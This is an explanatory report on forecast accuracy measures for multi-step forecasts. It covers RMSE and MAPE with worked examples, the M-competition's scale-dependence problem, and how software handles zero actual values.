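# RMSE, MAPE and symmetric MAPE for multi-step forecasts

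## Multi-step forecasts and their errors

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a shop's weekly sales or a country's quarterly output. Forecasters often need to predict several future values of a series, which is called multi-step forecasting. For example, a manufacturer who waits three months for parts has to estimate sales in each of those months before ordering. Once the periods have passed, the forecast has one error for each period. To compare two forecasts, people usually reduce each one's errors to a single number.

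Three popular measures for summarizing a multi-step forecast's errors in one number are the root mean square error (RMSE), the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). Roughly, RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, MAPE is the average absolute error as a percentage of the actual values, and sMAPE replaces the actual value in MAPE's denominator with the midpoint between actual and forecast. Although all three are calculated from the same errors, they can rank two forecasts differently.

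### Origin, steps and sign

The forecast origin, T, is the last period whose value the forecaster knows when making the forecast. The horizon, H, is the number of future periods the forecast covers. The step, h, runs from 1 to H and counts how many periods after T a value lies. If a forecaster has sales figures up to May and forecasts the next three months, T is May, H is 3, and the forecast for July is at step h = 2. Notation varies slightly between papers. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), for instance, uses h for the horizon.

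Let $y_{T+h}$ stand for the actual value at step h, and $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}$ for the forecast of that value from origin T. The subscript has to carry both times, because July's sales can have one forecast from May and another from June, and the June forecaster has an extra month of data. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast:

$$e_{T+h|T} = y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h|T}$$

With only one origin in play, $e_h$ is enough.

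Authors differ on how to calculate a forecast error. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) uses actual minus forecast, while *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses forecast minus actual. In a 2008 survey by Green and Tashman (2009), forecasters made good arguments for both. Under actual minus forecast, a forecast of 110 for an actual value of 100 has an error of −10 even though the forecast was too high, so the term "negative error" is easy to misread. From here on, this report therefore uses over-forecast (a forecast above the actual value) and under-forecast (a forecast below it) instead of "negative" and "positive" error.

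### Averaging over steps, origins and series

Suppose a company forecasts each of the next four weeks for 1,000 products, and repeats this every week for 26 weeks. It then has 104,000 errors, which vary by step, origin and series. An average over the four steps, for one product and one origin, shows how accurate a single multi-step forecast was. An average over the 26 origins, for the same product at step h = 2, shows how well the method forecasts that product two weeks ahead. An average over the 1,000 products shows how well the method performs across the range. A single figure for "forecast accuracy" generally combines all three, and readers cannot recover the separate averages from it.

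Hewamalage and colleagues point out that an analyst can summarise the errors at each step before combining the steps, give the steps different weights, and use one kind of average across the horizon and another across series. A median or a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) keeps a few series with huge errors from dominating the result, but the ordinary mean is better at showing that such series exist. A single perfect forecast, with its error of zero, also makes the whole geometric mean zero, so a method that did badly on every other series comes out best.

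The number of origins depends on the design of the test. In a fixed-origin test, the analyst picks one origin T, forecasts the H periods after it and compares the forecasts with the actual values. Forecasting competitions usually use this design because the organisers can keep the later values secret. For a single series, though, it gives only one error per step, and that error may depend a good deal on the time of year, such as the weeks before Christmas.

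A rolling-origin test moves T forward and forecasts again. With nine monthly values, a horizon of two, and origins at months 5, 6 and 7, the analyst forecasts months 6 and 7, then 7 and 8, then 8 and 9. This gives three errors at step 1 and three at step 2. The six errors are not independent, because month 7, for example, is forecast from both month 5 and month 6, but they are still much better evidence than the two errors from a single origin. Tashman (2000) set out guidelines for such tests and concluded that rolling origins can make a test on an individual series more efficient and more reliable.

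As the origin moves, the analyst can refit the model to the longer record, which Tashman calls "recalibrating", or keep the fitted model and only feed it the new values, which he calls "updating". With a rolling origin, values from one round's test period become training data for the next, and a programming error can give the model the values it is supposed to forecast.

### Point forecasts, distributions and scales

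A point forecast is a single number that predicts one future value. Usually a range of values is possible, and the predictive distribution is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to them. A multi-step forecast has one predictive distribution for each step.

A part might sell mostly in small quantities, with one large customer occasionally buying in bulk. For next week, the forecaster gives a 20% chance of selling none, 40% of selling 5, 30% of selling 10 and 10% of selling 60. The mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The median is 5, because neither the chance of selling fewer (20%) nor the chance of selling more (40%) exceeds 50%. Both are reasonable point forecasts, although the mean is more than double the median. The distribution is skewed, with a long tail of high values that raises the mean but not the median. Sales have a 90% chance of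 falling below the mean.

Someone told only to "predict next week's sales" could report either number. Gneiting objects to organisations asking for a point forecast and then scoring it with some error measure, without first telling the forecaster which feature of the distribution they want.

Hewamalage and colleagues restrict percentage measures to data on a ratio scale, meaning a scale with a meaningful zero. Sales are on a ratio scale because zero means no sales, and 20 units is twice 10 units whether one counts in units or in dozens. Temperature in Celsius is not, because its zero is the freezing point of water. If the actual temperature is 10°C and the forecast was 12°C, the error is 20% of the actual value. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 53.6 degrees, and the error is 7.2%. Changing the units does not make the forecast any better or worse, so the percentage does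 not measure its quality.

### Two forecasts for a product going out of sale

The same example illustrates all the measures. A shop sells a product that its manufacturer is about to withdraw. Sales in the last five months were 80, 95, 90, 104 and 98. At the end of the fifth month, called the forecast origin, two forecasters who know about the withdrawal each forecast sales for the next four months. Actual sales in those months are 100, 50, 10 and 2.

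| Step h | Actual | Forecast A | Error of A | Forecast B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | −10 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Which forecast is better? A is closer in the first two months, when the shop still sells a fair amount. B is closer in the last two, and exactly right at the end. The simplest summary is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors without regard to direction:

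$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |e_h|$$

For A this gives (10 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 5.25 units, and for B (20 + 10 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 7.75 units, so A is more accurate by this measure. Without the absolute values, A's over-forecasts and its one under-forecast partly cancel, and the average error is only −2.75 units. That average measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction, and a forecast with no bias can still be very inaccurate.

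Both forecasters did far better than the naïve forecast, which assumes that every future value will equal the last known one. It would have been 98 for all four months, with an MAE of 58.5. Forecasters use the naïve forecast as a minimum standard, and on some series it is hard to beat.

MAE alone cannot determine which forecast is better for every user. A buyer who must place one order for all four months needs a good forecast of total sales, which were 162 units. A's forecasts add up to 173 and B's to 131, so A is again the better guide. B would have been more useful to a manager deciding how much shelf space the product needs in its final weeks. The choice between squared, absolute and percentage errors depends largely on whether an error of two units in the last month should be judged against the 100 units sold in the first month or the two sold in the last.

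### Which measures forecasters have used

Academics have mostly used squared errors. In the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology, Gneiting found 208 papers that summarised forecasting performance with an average score or a transformation of one, such as RMSE. Of these, 177 used squared error, 51 absolute error and 17 absolute percentage error, with some papers using more than one. The two forecasting journals published 13 of the 17 papers that used absolute percentage error.

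Gneiting also collected the results of four surveys of practitioners, which show a different pattern in businesses. The surveys are Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*; Mentzer and Kahn (1995); McCarthy, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *The Evolution of Sales Forecasting Management*; and Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment?*.

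| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Gneiting attributes the popularity of percentages to businesses mostly forecasting demand, sales or costs, none of which can be negative. That seems right, though incomplete. The jump from 9% to 52%, however, is probably smaller than it looks, because the surveys asked different questions. Carbone and Armstrong handed out blank sheets at a conference and asked people to list the criteria that *should* be used to evaluate forecasting methods. Seven of the 75 practitioners wrote down MAPE, and another 14 wrote down accuracy without naming a measure. Fildes and Goodwin named four measures and asked people which ones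 they used. People will tick a measure on a list more often than they will write it on a blank sheet, and Carbone and Armstrong wondered whether a closed questionnaire would have produced the same answers.

In the 2007 working paper, 31.7% of the 120 respondents used MAE, compared with 36% in Gneiting's table. The journal version of *Against Your Better Judgment?* has a larger sample of 149, which may account for the difference. In the working paper, a quarter of respondents indicated no error measure. A further 27.5% ticked "average error", and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some of them had confused it with the mean absolute error. Most of the sample came from conferences for forecasting practitioners, so forecasters in general may well have been less careful.

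The latest of these shares is nearly twenty years old, but later surveys suggest that MAPE remained in common use for some time at least. When Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, surveyed 200 manufacturers, they asked for forecast error only as MAPE, at 1, 2, 3 and 12 months ahead. The average reply for individual items was about 40% at one month and 45% at twelve. Weller and Crone distrusted these figures because some firms had apparently reported their accuracy (say, 80%) instead of their error (20%). Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, had similar doubts about another industry survey, which gave an average forecast error of 39% for consumer goods without making clear how it was computed. Gilliland noted that MAPE and its weighted variant can give very different results on the same data.

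Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023, *Business forecasting methods*) surveyed 370 managers in 2020 and 2021. Of these managers, 44% said that their firms rarely or never used statistical or machine-learning methods. Among the organisations that used such methods at least sometimes, more than 90% said that they monitored forecast accuracy.

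## Root mean square error

For one series, forecast from one origin over H steps, the formula for RMSE is:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h^2}$$

The average under the root sign is the mean squared error (MSE). For a sales forecast, the MSE is in squared units of sales, which mean little to a buyer, and taking the root converts it back to ordinary units. MSE and RMSE rank forecasts in the same order because taking the root does not change which of two values is larger.

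For the product going out of sale, the squared errors are:

| Step h | Squared error of A | Squared error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 501 |

RMSE is √(145/4) = 6.02 units for A and √(501/4) = 11.19 units for B. The naïve forecast would have scored 69.4. B's RMSE is 86% higher than A's, whereas its MAE was 48% higher.

The margin grows because squaring gives large errors extra weight. A's miss in the first month makes up 10 of its 21 units of absolute error (48%), but 100 of its 145 units of squared error (69%). In the fourth month A forecast double the actual sales, but this adds only 4 units of squared error because the formula ignores the size of the actual value. Winkler and Murphy objected to this feature of error measures in a comment published with Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues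 in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). They wrote that anyone who looks only at errors is assuming that the actual value and the forecast do not matter once the difference between them is known.

With N series, an analyst can pool all the squared errors before taking the root:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{i,h}^2}$$

Here $e_{i,h}$ is the error for series $i$ at step $h$. The analyst can also compute an RMSE for each series and average the $N$ results, which generally gives a different value.

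### Bias and variance

A forecast that is 6 units too high every month has an RMSE of 6. So does one that is 6 too high and 6 too low in turn. The first forecaster could fix the problem by subtracting 6, while the second has no such easy remedy. To tell the two apart, write each error as the average error $\bar{e}$ plus a deviation from that average, and square it:

$$e_h^2 = \bar{e}^2 + 2\bar{e}(e_h - \bar{e}) + (e_h - \bar{e})^2$$

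Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes when one sums over the steps. Dividing by H leaves:

$$\text{MSE} = \bar{e}^2 + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(e_h - \bar{e})^2$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the errors. A's average error is −2.75, so its MSE of 36.25 splits into 7.56 of squared bias and 28.69 of variance. B under-forecast by 7.75 units on average, so its MSE of 125.25 splits into 60.06 of squared bias and 65.19 of variance. Bias therefore accounts for about a fifth of A's squared error and nearly half of B's. Adding 7.75 units to each of B's monthly forecasts would have reduced its RMSE from 11.19 to 8.07. However, that correction relies on hindsight, and four errors from a single origin are weak evidence that B's forecaster tends to under-forecast.

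The split also settles when one can read RMSE as the standard deviation of the errors, which is the square root of their variance. The two are equal only if the average error is zero. A's errors have a standard deviation of 5.36 against an RMSE of 6.02, and B's have 8.07 against 11.19. (Many programs divide by H − 1 when they calculate a standard deviation, which makes it slightly larger.)

People who treat RMSE as a standard deviation often expect about two-thirds of errors to fall within one RMSE of zero and 95% within two. This also requires the errors to be roughly normally distributed and, in a multi-step forecast, to have a similar spread at every step. Errors usually grow with the number of steps ahead, so a single RMSE for a twelve-month horizon will tend to overstate the uncertainty about the first month and understate it for the twelfth.

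### RMSE beside MAE

Applying the same algebra to the absolute errors, whose average is MAE, gives MSE = MAE² + the variance of the absolute errors. RMSE is therefore never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size.

There is an upper limit too. If one adds up n absolute errors and squares the total, the result contains every squared error plus a set of cross-products, none of them below zero. The sum of squared errors is therefore at most the square of the sum, which is n² × MAE². Dividing by n and taking the root gives:

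$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n}\,\text{MAE}$$

With four errors, the ratio of RMSE to MAE must lie between 1 and 2, and it reaches 2 when the forecast is perfect except for one miss. The ratio is 1.15 for A and 1.44 for B. B roughly fits the pattern of two equal misses and two perfect months, which would give a ratio of √2, or about 1.41.

A high ratio of RMSE to MAE means that a few errors account for most of the sum of squared errors. Unbiased, normally distributed errors give a ratio of about 1.25 in a large sample, so a ratio of 3 over several hundred errors is a good reason to inspect them individually. The ratio does not show whether the large errors come from one series, one bad week or the last few forecast steps. Its upper limit also rises with the number of errors, n, so it is best to compare ratios only between tests of similar size.

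### Scale dependence

RMSE is scale-dependent, meaning it changes with the units of the data. Counting sales in dozens divides every error by 12, so A's RMSE falls from 6.02 units to 0.50 dozen. This doesn't affect the comparison between A and B on a single series, because B's RMSE shrinks by the same factor. But judging an RMSE on its own requires knowing the scale of the series. A forecast with an RMSE of 6 would be excellent for a product that sells 10,000 units a month and useless for one that sells 5.

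Pooling squared errors across series can let the series with the largest values dominate the RMSE. On a series with values around 10,000, an error of 1% is 100 units and adds 10,000 to the total of squared errors. On a series with values around 10, an error of 50% is 5 units and adds 25, so it takes 400 of these errors to equal the single 1% error. Calculating the RMSE of each series separately and averaging the results only reduces this factor to 20.

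When the series have different units, the choice of units can determine which method has the lower pooled RMSE. Suppose that two methods each forecast one value in two series, a count of orders and a weight in tonnes. Method P misses by 3 orders and 1 tonne, and method Q by 1 order and 2 tonnes. The pooled RMSE is 2.24 for P and 1.58 for Q. With the weight in kilograms, the errors on that series become 1,000 and 2,000, and the pooled RMSE becomes 707 for P and 1,414 for Q, so P now has the lower error.

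Taylor, another of the 1992 commentators, described how researchers in finance get round this by taking logarithms of prices before calculating errors. A small error in a logarithm is roughly a proportional error in the price, so the RMSE of the logs is close to a root mean square percentage error. This works only for values above zero. The RMSSE removes the units in another way, by dividing by the error of the naïve forecast.

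*On the limitations of comparing mean square forecast errors* (1993) argues that, even for one series, a ranking by RMSE can depend on whether the data are expressed as levels (the values themselves) or differences (the changes from one period to the next). Suppose one forecaster's sales forecasts are 6 units too high in each of four months, and another's are alternately 5 units too low and 5 too high. On levels, their RMSEs are 6 and 5. On monthly changes, the first forecaster is wrong only about the first change, by 6 units, and has an RMSE of 3. The second is wrong by 5 units once and by 10 three times, for an RMSE of 9.0. Someone who wants to know how much sales will rise or fall next month should therefore prefer the first forecaster.

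### The M-competition

The best-known case of scale dependence comes from the M-competition, a forecasting contest named after its organiser, Spyros Makridakis. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) compared 24 forecasting methods on up to 1,001 real series from firms, industries and countries, some of them demographic. Each method forecast 6 steps ahead for yearly data, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly. Three of the methods ran only on a subset of 111 series, made up of every ninth one. The paper reported five measures, including MSE averaged over all the series.

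One entrant was a Bayesian method, which starts with prior probabilities for the parameters of its model and updates them as each observation arrives. In every period, it allowed for no change, a jump in level, a change of slope, or a one-off disturbance. Newbold, a statistician who had run an earlier, smaller contest, noted that no other method in the competition provided for outliers.

Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, collected responses from seven outside experts. Gardner pointed out that the Bayesian method had the best MSE on both the 1,001 series and the 111, though it was mediocre on the other measures. He thought the MSE results were hard to interpret because the levels of the series varied so much, and suggested grouping series of similar size. Geurts called MSE an excellent measure for one series but not useful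 when averaged over several. If a contest includes both gross national product and the unemployment rate, the average favours whichever method forecasts gross national product best. Newbold observed that multiplying some of the series by 1,000 would change the comparison.

The warnings were in print three years before Zellner (1986) argued for the Bayesian method in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that Zellner claimed it was the most accurate method in the competition because its RMSE was the lowest. Chatfield (1988), in *Apples, oranges and mean square error*, reexamined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking, while the other 996 had little effect on it. In the same year, Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, likewise concluded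 that a good MSE in their own competition came solely from doing well on a small number of series, because of scale.

The Bayesian method's good result on the 111 series adds little support to Zellner's claim, because those series were part of the 1,001 and the organisers averaged their raw squared errors in the same way. The smaller set also contains very large series that can dominate the average. Makridakis and colleagues had themselves noticed that MSE fluctuated between the two sets much more than the other measures did. One method, Automatic AEP, had one of the best MSEs on the 1,001 series and one of the worst on the 111. The Bayesian method may have been very good at forecasting a handful of large series, but its low RMSE is almost no evidence of how well it forecast the rest.

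By 1992 Chatfield thought that readers should disregard the M-competition's MSE results, and wrote that averaging raw MSE across series "can be disastrous". For a single series, however, he considered it perfectly reasonable to fit a model by least squares (choosing the parameters that minimise the squared errors) and then compare forecasts by MSE. Armstrong (2001) goes further in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* and advises against using MSE. The M-competition supports only Chatfield's narrower advice, because the problem there was averaging MSE across series. Armstrong also had evidence from Armstrong and Collopy's reliability test, but that too concerned comparisons across series.

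Pooling can be reasonable when the series share a unit. The M-competition mixed unrelated quantities, so the weight of each series depended partly on whether it was recorded in thousands or millions. A retailer whose series are all in euros may be content for the largest product lines to count most, but squaring gives those lines more weight than most retailers would want. A line with 100 times the sales and the same percentage errors gets 10,000 times the weight.

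### The case for RMSE

Gardner made the best practical argument for squared errors, which is that large errors often cost disproportionately more than small ones. A factory can absorb a small error in its sales forecast with overtime, subcontracting or a few layoffs. But it cannot add capacity at short notice, so after a large under-forecast it loses market share before it can expand. A large over-forecast can push output below the break-even point. Similarly, a manager on a fixed budget can cope with several small surprises more easily than with one big one.

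This is a good reason to penalise large errors heavily, but it does not show that squaring them is the right way to do so. RMSE treats one miss of 20 units as equal to four misses of 10, and few firms have checked whether their costs follow that pattern. RMSE also penalises over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size equally, although in Gardner's factory the two cause quite different damage. Researchers seldom argue the point. Ahlburg, who also commented in 1992, reviewed seventeen papers on population forecasting, four of which used RMSE, and found that none justified its choice of measure.

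Gardner's third example was inventory control. A firm holds safety stock, a reserve against unexpectedly high demand, and sets its size from the variability of past forecast errors, often using MSE. RMSE, unlike the standard deviation of the errors, includes bias. A firm that habitually over-forecasts already orders too much, and sizing the reserve by RMSE makes the reserve larger as well. The firm would do better to correct the forecast first and then base the reserve on the remaining errors.

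RMSE also has the advantage of being in the same units as the decision. Armstrong and Collopy advise against using RMSE to compare methods across series, but they thought it more useful to decision makers than the five other measures they tested. A stock manager, for example, loses money on surplus goods and missed sales, and can more easily estimate the cost of an error of 40 crates than of an error of 12%.

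The formula also doesn't divide by the data, so it can handle zeros and negative values. Two of the example series in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* are monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. Both include exact zeros, and the returns are sometimes negative, but an analyst can calculate an RMSE for either without dropping any observations. RMSE also works for temperatures. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit only multiplies it by 1.8, because the different zero points cancel when one subtracts the forecast from the actual value.

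RMSE suits the way many forecasters build their models. Most of the simpler methods in the M-competition chose their parameters by minimising squared one-step errors, and Newbold wondered why anyone who cared about absolute errors would fit a model by least squares. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the predictive distribution, so RMSE is a natural choice for someone who wants the mean. Fildes and Makridakis doubted that matching the fitting criterion to the evaluation criterion made much difference to which method won.

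### Outliers

Because RMSE squares each error, one extreme error can decide a comparison. Armstrong and Collopy mention mistakes in recording the data as a possible cause of such errors. Suppose that, in the example of the product going out of sale, a clerk enters the second month's sales as 5 instead of 50. A's forecast of 45 is now 40 too high, and B's forecast of 40 is 35 too high. A's RMSE becomes 20.7 and B's 20.2, so B ranks ahead only because its forecast was closer to the mistyped figure. The mistake also affects MAE, but it produces a tie at exactly 14 rather than reversing the order.

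Armstrong and Collopy consider outliers especially troublesome when an analyst is choosing the best of several methods, and less so when tuning a single one. A one-off event that no forecaster could have known about, such as a warehouse fire, has much the same effect as a typing error in the data. The error for that month will dominate the RMSE, and the method that ranks best will be whichever one happened to forecast closest to the outlier.

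At other times the extreme error matters most. Suppose forecast C misses by 2 units in each of 100 weeks, while forecast D misses by 1 unit in 99 weeks and by 30 in the other, when demand surges. D is closer 99% of the time and has the lower MAE, 1.29 against 2, but its RMSE is higher, 3.16 against 2. Any miss of more than about 17 units in the week of the surge would have given D the higher RMSE. Ranking the forecasts by RMSE would suit a hospital pharmacy that ran out of a drug that week, but probably not a newsagent that sold out of one magazine.

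An analyst who finds a suspicious error should find out what caused it before deciding whether to keep it. Correcting a typing error is uncontroversial, but discarding a real event because it worsens the average is much harder to defend, particularly if similar events will happen again. Taylor wrote that finance researchers would regard trimming outliers caused by occasional dramatic price moves as dubious, because these outliers are real and have important practical consequences.

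## Mean absolute percentage error and values near zero

The absolute percentage error (APE) of a forecast is the size of its error divided by the size of the actual value, in per cent. MAPE is the average of the APEs over the H steps:

$$\text{APE}_h = 100 \times \frac{|e_h|}{|y_{T+h}|} \qquad\qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{APE}_h$$

For the product going out of sale, the percentages are:

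| Step h | Actual | APE of A | APE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Total | | 160 points | 50 points |

MAPE is 160/4 = 40% for A and 50/4 = 12.5% for B. B scores much better on this measure, although its RMSE was 86% higher than A's. Most of the gap comes from the last month, when A's error was only 2 units, its smallest, but contributed 100 of its 160 percentage points. A's largest error, 10 units, contributed 10. Over the first three months, MAPE would be 20% for A and 16.7% for B.

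A's errors add up to 21 units, which is 13% of the 162 units sold, but its MAPE is 40%. A manager may well misread that as an error of 40% of sales. The naïve forecast of 98 a month has a MAPE of 1,444.5%, almost all of it from the last two months.

### The case for percentages

Percentage errors have no units. Recording a weight in kilograms instead of tonnes multiplies both the error and the actual value by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same. An analyst can therefore average percentage errors across series that measure different things without the largest numbers dominating the average, as they did with MSE in the M-competition. Armstrong and Collopy described MAPE as perhaps the most widely used unit-free measure. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, MAPE was the M-competition's primary measure, and most textbooks recommended it.

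Averaging percentages gives a small series as much influence as a large one, which is sometimes what the analyst wants. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, an article from the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder, gives the example of forecasting countries' economic output. One forecast is more accurate for the United States by 1% of $25 trillion, or $250 billion, and another is more accurate for Tuvalu by 190% of $66 million, or about $125 million. The second has the lower MAPE and is the right choice for someone who wants each country to count equally.

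The article adds that both economies are so large that a big error suggests a fault in the model rather than bad luck. For a product that sells about two units a day, a big error may just be bad luck. If the forecast is 2 and one customer stays at home, the actual value is 1 and the APE is 100%.

MAPE is also easy to explain. Managers and executives who have never heard of a squared error understand what "12% out" means. Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*, thinks this is largely why it has stayed popular, even though most forecasters have known about its flaws for years.

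MAPE works best on positive data well away from zero. If a series always lies between 90 and 110, dividing by the actual value is much like dividing by 100, and MAPE will usually rank forecasts as MAE does. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, a technical report on forecasting pharmaceutical sales, used artificial data in which daily sales ranged from 16 to 268 units and averaged 120. Their forecasts had an average RMSE of 12.55 units, or about 10.4% of average sales, and a MAPE of 10.09%. Some test-period information had leaked into the models, so neither figure is a good guide to their accuracy, but both summarise the same errors and are close.

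### Actual values near zero

Suppose the units in the example are cases of ten, and in the fourth month the shop sells only two single items, or 0.2 of a case, instead of two cases, while both forecasts stay the same. A's forecast of 4 is now 3.8 too high, which is 1,900% of the actual value. Its MAPE jumps from 40% to 490%, while its RMSE rises only from 6.02 to 6.23. B's forecast of 2 was right before and is now 900% too high, so B's MAPE rises from 12.5% to 237.5%.

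If the shop sells nothing in the fourth month, A's APE is 4 divided by 0, which is undefined, so the average is undefined too. Forecasting zero correctly doesn't help, because 0 divided by 0 is also undefined. Tichy argues that this problem has become more serious as firms forecast in finer detail. A retailer that used to forecast monthly sales for a region may now forecast daily sales of each product in each shop, and many of those values are small or zero.

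One might hope that a few absurd percentages would average out in a large enough test. For many kinds of data they never do. Let $f(y)$ be the density of the predictive distribution, meaning the curve whose area over any range of values gives the probability of that range. If the forecast is $c$ and the actual value cannot be negative, the expected APE is:

$$E[\text{APE}] = 100\int_0^\infty \frac{|y-c|}{y}\,f(y)\,dy$$

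When $y$ is close to zero, the error $|y-c|$ is close to $c$. Suppose the density stays above some positive level $m$ all the way down to zero. Then, for a small number $\varepsilon$ and an even smaller number $\delta$, the actual values between $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ contribute at least:

$$100\,(c-\varepsilon)\,m\int_\delta^\varepsilon \frac{dy}{y} = 100\,(c-\varepsilon)\,m\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

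The logarithm grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, so the expected APE is infinite for every forecast above zero. (A forecast of exactly zero has an APE of 100% whatever happens, which hints at the reward for forecasting low.)

For example, take a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and a forecast of 50. Actual values between 0.1 and 1 occur 0.9% of the time and add about 114 percentage points to the expected APE. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 are ten times rarer, but their percentage errors are about ten times larger, so they add another 115 points. Each further tenfold step toward zero adds about 115 more. A test with ten times as many observations will usually include actual values closer to zero, and its MAPE will tend to be about 115 points higher.

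*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* raises a similar objection to relative errors, which divide a forecast's error by a benchmark forecast's error. The benchmark's error can also be almost zero, and the resulting ratios have no well-defined mean.

The expected APE is finite if the density of the actual value falls to zero fast enough as the value approaches zero. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, meets this condition. In whole-number sales data, the smallest value above zero is one unit, which limits the APE of a given forecast when sales are not zero. However, the chance of selling exactly zero, which leaves the APE undefined, is often substantial.

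### What to do with the zeros

There are several ways to keep using MAPE when an actual value is zero. The table shows what each does to the example if fourth-month sales are exactly zero and the forecasts are still 4 from A and 2 from B.

| Treatment | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the month and average the other three | 20% | 16.7% |
| Count the month as having no error | 15% | 12.5% |
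| Add 1 unit to every denominator | 114% | 62.1% |
| Add 100 units to every denominator | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Take the median of the four APEs | 25% | 20% |

The results for A range from 4% to 114%, and A overtakes B with the largest constant. Anyone comparing MAPEs from two companies or papers therefore needs to know how each handled the zeros.

Dropping the month is common in software. The manual for SAS, a commercial statistics package, gives the usual formula in *Statistics of Fit* and notes that the sum ignores observations with an actual value of zero. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, objects that this treats the forecasts for those periods as irrelevant. If a shop sells nothing in a month, forecasts of 100 and 1,000 have the same effect on the MAPE, although the second could leave the shop with far more unsold stock. Dropping zeros can also discard most of the test data. For a spare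 part with no sales in 80% of weeks, the test covers only the other 20%.

Counting the month as having no error is worse, because it lowers the average. *PyTorch Loss Functions*, from the documentation of the Python forecasting library Darts, describes a MAPE training loss that replaces infinite and undefined terms with 0. A model trained with this loss is not penalized for errors where the actual value is zero. For evaluating finished forecasts, the library's APE function stops with an error message if any actual value is zero, and Darts suggests using a scaled error instead.

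Other packages avoid dividing by zero by putting a tiny number in the denominator. In an example from *mean_absolute_percentage_error* in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the actual values are 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and the forecasts are 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The forecasts are good, but the function returns 112,589,990,684,262.48, as a fraction rather than a percentage. *metric_mean_absolute_percentage_error* in Keras, a library for training neural networks, sets a default minimum denominator of one ten-millionth, which would make the average for the same forecasts about 250,000, roughly 450 million times smaller. Neither number measures how good the forecasts are, but both are so large that the problem is easy to notice.

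A larger constant is more dangerous because its results are more believable. If we add 1 unit to every denominator in the example, the zero month still dominates. Adding 100 makes the denominators fairly similar, so the result is close to MAE divided by a fixed number, and A wins, as it does on MAE. The analyst can therefore favour either forecaster by choosing the constant. The constant also makes the result depend on the units of measurement, which percentages were meant to prevent, since adding 1 to sales in dozens is the same as adding 12 to sales in single items.

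It is safer for a program to show when a MAPE calculation has failed. The R package described in R Documentation's *Mean Absolute Percent Error* returns an infinite value or "not a number" when an actual value is zero, and its manual suggests other measures. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend reporting undefined cases and how much of the data they affect, instead of silently inserting an arbitrary constant.

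In *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, a commentary on Tichy's article, Kolassa (2023) agrees that MAPE's flaws have more serious consequences as forecasting changes. *Error measures*, a chapter from a textbook on demand forecasting, draws on that commentary to warn that the treatment of zeros affects both the size of MAPE and which forecast is best. The second effect matters more, because a consistent rule for handling zeros makes this year's MAPE comparable with last year's but can still lead forecasters to choose the wrong forecast.

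### Trimming and the median

Small actual values above zero need a different remedy, because their APEs are defined but may be enormous. One option is trimming, which discards a fixed share of the APEs, starting with the most extreme, before averaging the rest. Another is to use the median of the APEs, called the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE). With more than two forecasts, raising the largest APE from 200% to 20,000% does not change the MdAPE.

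Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, explain the drawbacks of trimming the MAPE. There is no objective rule for how much to trim, so analysts usually choose a level by experimenting. Absolute percentage errors have a long tail of high values, so trimming that tail gives a mean systematically below the true one. The size of this bias depends on the number of observations as well as the share trimmed, so two trimmed MAPEs may not be comparable even if both analysts trimmed 2%.

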